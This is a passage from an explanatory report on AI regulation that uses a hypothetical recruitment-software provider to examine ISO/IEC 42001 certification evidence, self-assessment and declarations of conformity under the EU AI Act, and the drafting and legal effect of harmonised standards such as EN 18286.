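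David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) matched ISO 9001-certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, nearly 1,000 in all. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Certification was thus associated with clear benefits for the business and a much smaller one for workers' safety, which ISO 9001 doesn't target. ISO/IEC 42001 certification might likewise benefit a company that sells software for ranking applicants more than it benefits the applicants.

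Averages also hide companies that obtain a certificate without changing much, which researchers call decoupling. Olivier Boiral (2007) studied nine Canadian organisations certified to ISO 14001 and found that many employees treated the system as paperwork with little connection to their daily work. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) compared certified facilities and found that those that had implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly. A customer couldn't have told the two groups apart by their certificates.

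Auditors may overlook such companies partly because the audited company usually chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of this arrangement on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Companies also choose and pay the certifiers of their AI management systems, as Pellworth would. Accreditation adds some outside supervision but doesn't change this arrangement.

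### How far the evidence carries over to AI

No study yet seems to compare outcomes at companies with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard dates only from December 2023. AWS announced its accredited certificate in November 2024 and described itself as the first major cloud provider to have one.

ISO 14001 is the closest parallel because it has the same kind of requirements and audit. On that evidence, an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the ranking software would be a modest reason to expect better conduct from Pellworth. A statement by Pellworth that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 is more like early Responsible Care and deserves less trust.

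Some differences weaken the parallel. US factories had to report their toxic emissions and faced inspectors and fines under pollution law, so an environmental manager had firm targets and good reasons to meet them. Pellworth chooses its own measure of fairness, and the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to it until December 2027. Software also changes faster than a factory. If Pellworth releases a new version every month, about a dozen versions will reach customers between annual audits.

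New York City's bias audits could supply part of the missing evidence. A researcher could compare the impact ratios of hiring tools before and after their sellers gained a certificate, using uncertified sellers' tools as a comparison group. The researcher would need to confirm that each certified seller's tool was within the certificate's scope, and bad results might be missing because employers can withhold them.

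## When does a provider's own declaration have legal force in the EU?

The EU AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so it requires less outside checking than certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard, which involves an external audit. Pellworth can examine its own ranking software, declare that it meets the Act's requirements and start selling it without an independent assessor. This declaration carries more weight than the sentence on the company's product page, because the Act specifies what a provider must do before signing and lets authorities punish one that signs without having done it. For recruitment software, these duties start on 2 December 2027.

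### Is the ranking software high-risk?

Under Article 6 of the Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. A system is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of an employment use.

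The provider decides what its system is for, but its marketing counts as part of that decision. The Act's definition of intended purpose, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers the instructions for use, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". Pellworth's product page therefore has legal effect, because it helps define the system's intended purpose. If Pellworth advertises there that the software ranks applicants, it can't avoid the high-risk category by writing in the manual that the software only "organises" applications.

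Pellworth's system also isn't exempt just because a recruiter makes the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines state that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so having it can't also be a reason for exemption.

### When a provider exempts itself

Article 6(3) lets providers declare that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it could do little harm. The system must meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. Freshfields give the example of software that turns unstructured data into structured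 data. A Pellworth tool that only copied CVs in different layouts into one standard table might qualify.

The ranking software can't qualify, because a system in an Annex III area is always high-risk if it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. Ranking applicants by suitability seems to require this. Pellworth also couldn't avoid the rule by selling the table tool and the ranking model as two products that work together. Under the draft guidelines, as Arthur Cox explain, systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision.

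A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, give the document to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, kept the requirement but shortened the entry. The provider no longer has to publish a summary of why it considers the system exempt or list the countries where it sells the system, but it still has to name the condition for exemption it relies on.

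Losing the summary matters more than losing the list, because a journalist or a trade union can still find out that a company claims to sell a "narrow procedural" hiring tool but can no longer read the argument for that claim. Authorities can request the full assessment, but they first need a reason to ask.

If an authority has sufficient reason to doubt an exemption, it must evaluate the system. Under Article 80, a provider that misclassified its system has to bring it into compliance by a set deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. This is fair to a company that made an honest mistake about an unclear boundary, but a company with a weak argument also risks little by claiming the exemption first, as long as nobody can prove it meant to avoid the requirements.

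### From the requirements to the signature

Suppose Pellworth plans to release version 4.0 of its ranking software in early 2028. The software must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The right-hand column shows the kind of evidence the company might need.

| Article | Requirement | Possible evidence for version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management over the system's whole life | An analysis of how the ranking could disadvantage older applicants, and what Pellworth did about it |
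| 10 | Suitable data, examined for bias | The origin of the past applications in the training data, and the groups they under-represent |
| 11 | Technical documentation | The model's design, the tests and their results |
| 12 | Automatic record-keeping | Logs that show when the software produced each ranking |
| 13 | Information for users of the system | Instructions that disclose weaknesses, such as lower accuracy for people with career breaks |
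| 14 | Human oversight | A screen on which the recruiter can see reasons and change a rank |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Error rates, and tests with misspelled applications |

Unlike most principle frameworks, the Act has a rule for conflicts between privacy and fairness. Under Article 4a, added in 2026, a provider may process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to test for bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must also secure the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

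Pellworth then has to carry out a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. For recruitment software the procedure is "internal control", which *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out in a few lines. The company makes three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
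2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the requirements in the table.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the software, and the way it will monitor the software after sale, match the documentation.

Annex VI doesn't require anyone outside the development team to take part, not even the second reviewer that ISO/IEC recommend for ordinary declarations. It also sets no test or pass mark, so the quality of the assessment depends on the documentation. Annex IV of the Act lists what the documentation must contain, including the metrics used for accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. If Pellworth did this conscientiously, it would find that its current screen gives recruiters no way to change a rank. Otherwise it could miss the fault, and nobody else would see the file before the software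 went on sale.

After the assessment, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software. The mark is the provider's own indication that the system conforms, though many buyers mistake it for official approval. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so a CE mark without a number on recruitment software means that the provider did the checking.

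Finally, Pellworth registers itself and the software in the EU database and includes a copy of the declaration. Entries for this kind of system are public, so an applicant could look up the declaration without asking Pellworth or the employer.

### What signing changes

Article 47 and Annex V specify what the declaration must contain and how long the provider must keep it. The table compares the declaration with Pellworth's product page.

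| | Sentence on the product page | EU declaration of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our AI" | Name, type and any other reference needed to trace it |
| Claim | "Aligned with" four texts | Conformity with the Act and with any other EU law that calls for such a declaration; compliance with data protection law |
| Basis | None given | The harmonised standards or common specifications used, if any, and the notified body's assessment, if there was one |
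| Responsibility | None stated | The provider's name and address, and a statement that it bears sole responsibility |
| Signature | None | Place, date, signature, and the signatory's name and function |
| Later changes | Pellworth can edit or delete it at any time | Pellworth must keep it up to date |
| Storage | No duty | Ten years, with a copy for authorities on request |
| Sanctions under the Act | None for the sentence itself | Orders to correct or withdraw the system, and fines |

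(Consumer law may still penalise a false sentence on a web page.)

By drawing up the declaration, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance with the requirements, so Pellworth can't later argue that "our AI" meant a different product or that a contractor trained the model. The person who signs acts on behalf of the company, and fines under the Act fall on the company.

A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale, can demand the technical documentation and the training and test data. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through that authority if they need them for their work. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, people affected by a system can complain to the authority and obtain an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. The applicant in 140th place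 would request that explanation from the employer, which made the decision, and not from Pellworth.

Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. If Pellworth has 80 employees and a turnover of €20 million, it could pay at most €600,000. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. Misleading an authority that has asked for information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, or at most €200,000 for Pellworth.

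The provider must also keep the declaration up to date as the software changes. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If Pellworth described its monthly retraining in the documentation from the start and set limits on how far the model may drift, the retraining needs no new assessment. If it adds a feature that recommends current employees for promotion, it has changed the software's purpose and needs a new assessment.

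### Which systems need a notified body?

Article 43 requires providers in seven of the eight areas in Annex III to use internal control. The exception is biometric systems, such as remote face recognition.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including recruitment | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | Only if the provider wants one |
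| Biometrics in other cases | Annex VII | Yes |
| Products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to the AI requirements | Often, depending on that law |

Most of the harmonised standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. If they are not finished in time, a company that wants to sell face recognition will need a notified body to assess its system.

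Pellworth couldn't get a notified body's approval under the Act. A member state designates each notified body for particular types of system, and the list of types in the 2026 amendment includes regulated products and biometric systems but not recruitment software. Pellworth can still hire an auditor privately, which might reveal faults and impress customers, but it would still have to make the legal declaration itself.

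### What the PIP scandal shows about outside assessment

Under the Annex VII procedure, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality system. It can ask for further tests or carry out its own, but much of the evidence still comes from the provider. The best-known failure of this kind of assessment in Europe involved a medical product.

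Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold CE-marked breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, assessed its quality system and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The company had hidden this from TÜV Rheinland, which never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

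In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or read business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. By then the EU had rewritten its law on medical devices, which now requires surprise audits at least once every five years.

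A dishonest software company could copy PIP's method by giving the assessor a carefully balanced model and its customers a cheaper one. An assessor could find the switch quickly by getting a customer's copy and comparing the two files, which is easier than cutting open an implant. Reading documents alone would not reveal the switch.

The PIP case mainly shows that announced visits and supplied documents are poor protection against fraud, and internal control offers even less. It is weaker evidence against outside assessment of honest companies. The fault in Pellworth's recruiter screen is an ordinary design mistake that nobody has tried to hide, and an assessor who opened the software would notice it.

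### Should providers assess themselves?

In a 2021 joint opinion on the proposed AI Act, the EU's data protection authorities argued that high-risk AI should generally undergo third-party assessment before sale. Their case is strong for recruitment software, because a wrong assessment would harm applicants, who don't choose the software and rarely learn how it ranked them.

The legislators explained in the Act's preamble that they were limiting third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers had experience mainly in product safety. A certifier who knows how to test a lift doesn't necessarily know how to test a ranking model for discrimination. Later delays supported this concern about capacity. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in 2025, it cited delays in designating both national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. If every provider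 of hiring, credit-scoring and exam-grading software had needed a notified body, many would have had to wait, which would have been hardest for small companies.

Cost is a less convincing reason. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that verification would add roughly €3,000 to €7,500 for a typical high-risk system costing about €170,000. Even if the true figure were several times higher, many providers could afford it once. The expense would be serious for companies that modify their software often and need a new assessment each time.

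The legal scholar Raposo criticises the Act from the other direction, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment allowed more time without fixing this. A company that shares this view would be unlikely to welcome an outside assessor as well. But Raposo objects mostly to the requirements themselves, which are just as demanding without an assessor for a provider that takes them seriously.

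Self-assessment relies mostly on checks after the sale. In the earlier example of a €50,000 contract, a 10% chance of losing €600,000, which is also Pellworth's maximum fine, made a false statement unprofitable. With a 1% chance of detection, the expected fine falls to €6,000 and the false statement becomes profitable. Real fines will often be below the maximum, though an order to withdraw the software could cost more than the fine. The declaration's credibility therefore depends on the authorities' willingness to open files, and New York City's experience with bias audits shows how little an authority may find if it lacks expertise and waits for complaints.

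Article 43 empowers the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to recruitment and the other self-assessed areas. The Commission must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. As long as few bodies qualify, limited capacity will weigh against any extension.

### What "EU AI Act compliant" can mean in December 2026

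The amendment postponed the rules that matter most to Pellworth:

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June (Parliament's briefing gives 29 May). Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for Annex III. The EU said it acted because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

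Only the high-risk rules on classification, requirements, and the duties of providers and users were postponed. The articles on conformity assessment and the EU declaration have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but for now there are no applicable high-risk requirements for Pellworth to assess its software against. If its page says "EU AI Act compliant" in December 2026, that can't mean the ranking software fulfils high-risk duties under the Act, because none apply to it yet.

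The words could refer to the parts of the Act that do apply. Pellworth must not sell software that reads emotions in the workplace, must help its staff learn about AI, and must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. A company can meet all these duties and still sell a ranking model that nobody has tested for bias. "We are preparing for the requirements of December 2027" would be more accurate, and an employer could then ask for the draft technical documentation.

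Even after that date, some ranking software will lawfully have no declaration. The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly from then on. According to the amendment's preamble, one unit lawfully sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. If Pellworth sells version 3.1 to a single customer in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design, it could still sell that version to new private employers in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

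The exemption gives Pellworth a reason to leave the recruiter's screen as it is. If the company rebuilt the screen so that people could move an applicant up, an authority might treat this as a significant design change, and the full set of duties would then apply. An employer that buys ranking software in 2028 should therefore ask when the provider first sold this version and whether it has an EU declaration.

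## What do harmonised standards and codes of practice add to a provider's word?

When Pellworth assesses its own ranking software, it has to decide what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy and by human oversight that works "effectively". An authority may later disagree on both. A harmonised standard, a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law, reduces this uncertainty by turning the Act's general words into more detailed requirements. A company that meets those requirements also gains a presumption of conformity with the corresponding parts of the law. Codes of practice, which the Act uses for general-purpose AI models, also provide detail, but following one does not give a company that presumption.

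### How a standard gains legal effect

The process starts with a request from the Commission. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management.

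Experts appointed by the national bodies write the drafts in working groups. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body, and normally to a formal vote of the members. After CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The review follows a checklist that the European Commission described in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, so that a company can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. These criteria are close to the definition of an auditable requirement, so a standard that passes the review should be much easier to check than the OECD principles on Pellworth's product page.

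A harmonised standard has no legal effect until its citation appears in the EU's Official Journal, even if companies can already buy it. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, systems that conform to a cited standard are presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities.

Suppose a future standard on human oversight requires that a recruiter can change any rank and that the software logs each change, and Pellworth rebuilds its screen to comply. The company would then no longer have to persuade an authority that this amounts to effective oversight. The authority would instead have to show that Pellworth hadn't followed the standard, or produce evidence that the oversight was ineffective, such as logs in which recruiters approved 200 names in under a minute and never moved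 anyone.

The presumption applies only if Pellworth actually conforms to the standard. But recruitment software needs only internal control, so no outsider has to confirm this before the software goes on sale. A customer would still be relying on Pellworth's word, although its claim would now refer to a standard precise enough for someone to prove the claim false.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. After they missed it, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August. They missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliament.

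In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two organisations' technical boards adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the members would skip the formal vote. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

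One standard was ready by then. The table pairs the main standards with the Act's articles, based on the standards' titles in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Question it should help Pellworth answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Which harms to applicants must the company consider? |
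| Data (Article 10) | prEN 18284 | Are the past applications good enough to train on? |
| Bias (Article 10) | prEN 18283 | How should it measure the gap between men and women? |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | What must the software record about each ranking? |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | What must the instructions tell employers? |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | What must the recruiter's screen allow? |
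| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Could an applicant manipulate the ranking? |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Which procedures must the company have? |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | How should it carry out and record its own assessment? |

Only EN 18286 has a citation in the Official Journal. The data sheet dates from July 2026, but the European Parliament's briefing still described the other standards as under development in October. For accuracy, which Article 15 also covers, the data sheet lists a European draft on computer vision, which doesn't help a company whose software reads text. An international standard on language systems is also in preparation.

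EN 18286 took about a year from its public draft in October 2025 to its citation in October 2026. The rules for recruitment software apply from 2 December 2027, so at that pace a standard that enters its public enquiry after December 2026 would come too late. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has a better chance of being cited in time, since the Slovenian edition of the draft is dated July 2026. Skipping the formal vote could speed up other drafts, but the Commission would still have to review them.

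JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to how these standards fit together, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. The guide will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity. If Pellworth announced that it followed "the JTC 21 documents", a customer would need to ask which ones.

### What EN 18286 asks of Pellworth

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*) and announced the citation five days later (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). In the three months between adoption and citation, Pellworth could have met the standard without gaining any presumption of conformity from it.

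In CEN's draft for public comment, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers. Pellworth therefore has to identify those requirements first and build its procedures around them. Under an ordinary management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, it could largely choose its own definition of success.

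The draft has clauses on several duties that Naderi and colleagues found missing from ISO/IEC 42001, including a strategy for regulatory compliance and the reporting of serious incidents. Other clauses cover the supply chain, changes to AI systems and monitoring after sale. A separate clause deals with risks to the management system, such as the departure of the only employee who knows how to run the bias test. The clauses on the product cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

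The draft also defines a complaint as a statement that an AI system breaks the rules or "has caused or is causing harm". The complainant doesn't have to be a customer, so a letter from the applicant in 140th place would qualify. The draft's annex on consulting affected people about their fundamental rights is weaker, because CEN labelled it "informative", which means it contains guidance rather than requirements.

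EN 18286 gives providers a concrete text for one of the ten areas in the Commission's request, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates its effect by announcing that it "changes everything". The standard covers the organisation, so a company could meet it in full and still sell recruitment software whose interface breaks Article 14. For more on fundamental rights, the draft of EN 18286 referred readers to an annex of the risk management standard, which was then only a working draft.

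EN 18286 does not fit the Commission's checklist well. One criterion is that requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not a company's competence or resources, but the draft has clauses on both competence and resources. The Commission cited the standard anyway. That decision seems reasonable, because Article 17 itself regulates the organisation, but it shows that officials apply the checklist with some discretion.

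### Two mappings in one document

EN 18286 contains two crosswalks that look much alike. Annex ZA links its clauses to the AI Act and covers Article 17(1), which lists what a quality management system must contain, and part of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. Annex C links its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001. (In the 2025 draft this was Annex D.)

The draft labels both Annex ZA and Annex C "informative", but they differ in law because only Annex ZA indicates how far the presumption of conformity extends. It maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, as such an annex does in any harmonised standard. Once the Commission had cited the standard, Pellworth could use Annex ZA to look up which parts of the Act it could claim to meet by following the standard. Annex C, like any other crosswalk, can show a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate which documents it may be able to reuse.

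Pellworth's certificate does not give it the presumption of conformity with Article 17, even if it covers the clauses listed in Annex C and Annex ZA links those clauses to Article 17. The presumption requires conformity with EN 18286 itself, and a link in Annex C may be only a partial overlap. The Commission has also assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support a presumption for Article 17 on its own, and ruled it unsuitable.

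### Does the presumption reach Article 17?

The wording of the Act leaves a gap, because the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems does not cover Article 17. Article 40(1) limits that presumption to "the requirements set out in Section 2" of the chapter on high-risk AI. Section 2 consists of Articles 8 to 15, and Article 17 is in Section 3, on the obligations of providers and others.

On a literal reading, EN 18286 gives Pellworth a presumption of conformity only for the part of Article 11(1) that it covers, and none for the quality management system, which is the standard's main subject. In its standardisation request, the European Commission describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which supports this reading.

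But the same request asked for a standard on quality management, and the Commission cited the resulting standard. When the Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, it treated Article 17 as a provision for which a standard could give a presumption of conformity. It would have been odd to spend three years obtaining a harmonised standard that lacked the main legal benefit of one. A court that looked at the purpose of the system might well conclude that the presumption extends to Article 17, though the wording supports the literal reading.

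Suppose an authority doubts that Pellworth's procedure for reporting incidents is adequate. On the broad reading, the authority must show what is wrong with the procedure, whereas on the literal reading, Pellworth must show that it satisfies Article 17. Pellworth would still have a good argument in that case, because it followed a text that the Commission had reviewed for this purpose. But since it might have to prove compliance, a cautious provider would keep evidence for each item in Article 17(1) instead of filing only a statement that it conforms to EN 18286.

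### Should private bodies make choices about rights?

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the AI standards were being made. The group cited *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about defective building stone, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. It argued that the people who write standards should therefore be subject to the same principles of openness and accountability as other lawmakers.

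The concern is stronger for AI than for building stone. Pellworth's software passes the equal opportunity test but fails the four-fifths rule. If the standard on bias required one of these measures, a committee of experts would in effect have decided whether 44 women on the shortlist were enough. Choosing a measure is partly a technical question, since some measures need data that companies don't have. But it also involves deciding what men and women are owed, and engineers have no special authority on that.

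The Commission replied that it controls the whole process. It writes the request and receives a report every six months. Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit for regulation and compliance. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

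These are real controls, but they leave the hardest choices largely to the committee. The Commission says it must ensure that a standard matches the law but has no power to interfere with technical content beyond that. This review is weakest where the Act is imprecise and gives the drafters the most freedom. A reviewer can see whether a standard falls short of a precise requirement, but almost any sensible threshold would match a requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

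The Commission also relies on its own staff, not outside consultants, to review the AI standards. The unit that advises the drafters will help judge their work. Its officials know the drafts well and can raise problems early, but they may find it harder to reject a text they have guided for years.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, in a decision summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review was meaningful. This largely answers the charge that nobody supervises the drafters. It doesn't settle whether the drafters should be making such choices, because an ombudsman examines how an institution does its job, not whether legislators gave the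 job to the right people.

### Who sits on the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory also argued that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Commission holds no official statistics on the committee's make-up, and the experts' document-sharing platform shows only which national body appointed each of them. An "independent" consultant may have technology companies as clients, which is why the complainants asked for consultants to disclose their clients. A headcount also doesn't measure influence. A company can pay an engineer to spend several days a week on a draft, while a charity's representative may have a dozen other files to handle.

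The EU tries to reduce this imbalance by funding four organisations representing interests that might otherwise be overlooked. The amounts are yearly averages and cover all of the organisations' work on standards, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Leads the group drafting the standards on risk, quality management and conformity assessment |
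| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Trade unions have the clearest interest in recruitment software but receive the smallest of the four grants. Still, large technology companies don't seem to have total control over standards-writing. A representative of small businesses leads the group that produced EN 18286, and other organisations, including Equinet, a network of equality bodies, take an active part.

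The Commission also defends industry's role, on the grounds that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the result. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good argument against excluding such people, but a much weaker one against the complaint's more modest request, which was to publish who employs them.

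### Can the public read the standards?

Companies usually have to buy standards. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Court of Justice ruled in their favour in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because these standards form part of EU law and people should be able to read the law.

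The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. On the Commission's reading, EN 18286 has been one of these since 14 October 2026, so the applicant in 140th place could ask for a copy and compare it with what Pellworth does. This makes a claim of conformity easier to challenge. A customer can read Annex ZA's subject matter in the Act itself, for free and without a request, but the clauses that Pellworth would have to follow are in the standard.

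The ruling has not made the drafting of standards public. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect and are therefore not part of EU law. It adds that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn part of their income from selling standards. Their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to get more people involved in standardisation, warns that all ongoing projects are confidential.

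The distinction makes legal sense, but it means the choices are already made by the time the public can read the final text as law. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, since anyone can read and comment on a draft. The discussion that produced the draft is not open in the same way, and readers would learn little from the draft about why a committee had preferred one measure of bias to another.

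During the inquiry, Anjinho asked the Commission whether it had legal instruments to require more transparency from the standards bodies. The final decision only makes suggestions. It encourages the Commission to use the means it has, a request that the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) presented as the main news of the case.

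### Speed against consensus

Standards bodies normally work by consensus, which gives small participants some power to delay a text they consider harmful. The measures of October 2025 reduced that power. A small group finishes the late drafts, and the working groups receive them for information and final comments. If members skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry, they address the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard.

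Suppose a trade union points out during the enquiry that the draft standard on human oversight doesn't require the software to explain its rankings. Under the accelerated procedure, the first version could still go to the Commission with that fault. If the Commission also missed it, Pellworth could gain the presumption of conformity for a screen that lists 200 names without explanation.

CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. They also had little time. Without standards, each provider has to work out alone what the Act requires. A standard that arrives in 2029 would be too late to help providers in 2027, and a second version can correct faults in one published sooner. But companies design products around the first version, so an early mistake may last longer than the drafters intend.

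EN 18286 seems not to have skipped the formal approval vote, since iTeh, a company that sells standards, lists one that closed on 11 June 2026.

### If the standards fail

As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give the same kind of presumption as a harmonised standard. It may do so if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or a standard doesn't sufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights, provided that no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time.

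Common specifications would meet some of the objections to private drafting. The Commission is a public institution, its acts appear in the Official Journal free of charge, and citizens can hold it to account through the European Parliament. But it has fewer specialists than JTC 21 and would depend on outside advice, quite possibly from the same companies. Providers would also have less freedom to use other technical solutions, because under the Act those that don't follow a common specification must justify their alternative as at least equivalent.

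In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would help Pellworth understand the Act but wouldn't shift the burden of proof. If the standard on human oversight is not ready by December 2027, the company will have to show that its recruiter's screen complies with the wording of the Act itself.

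### A code instead of a standard

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act. Harmonised standards could give their providers a presumption of conformity too, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliament. The Commission refers these providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all of these providers. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

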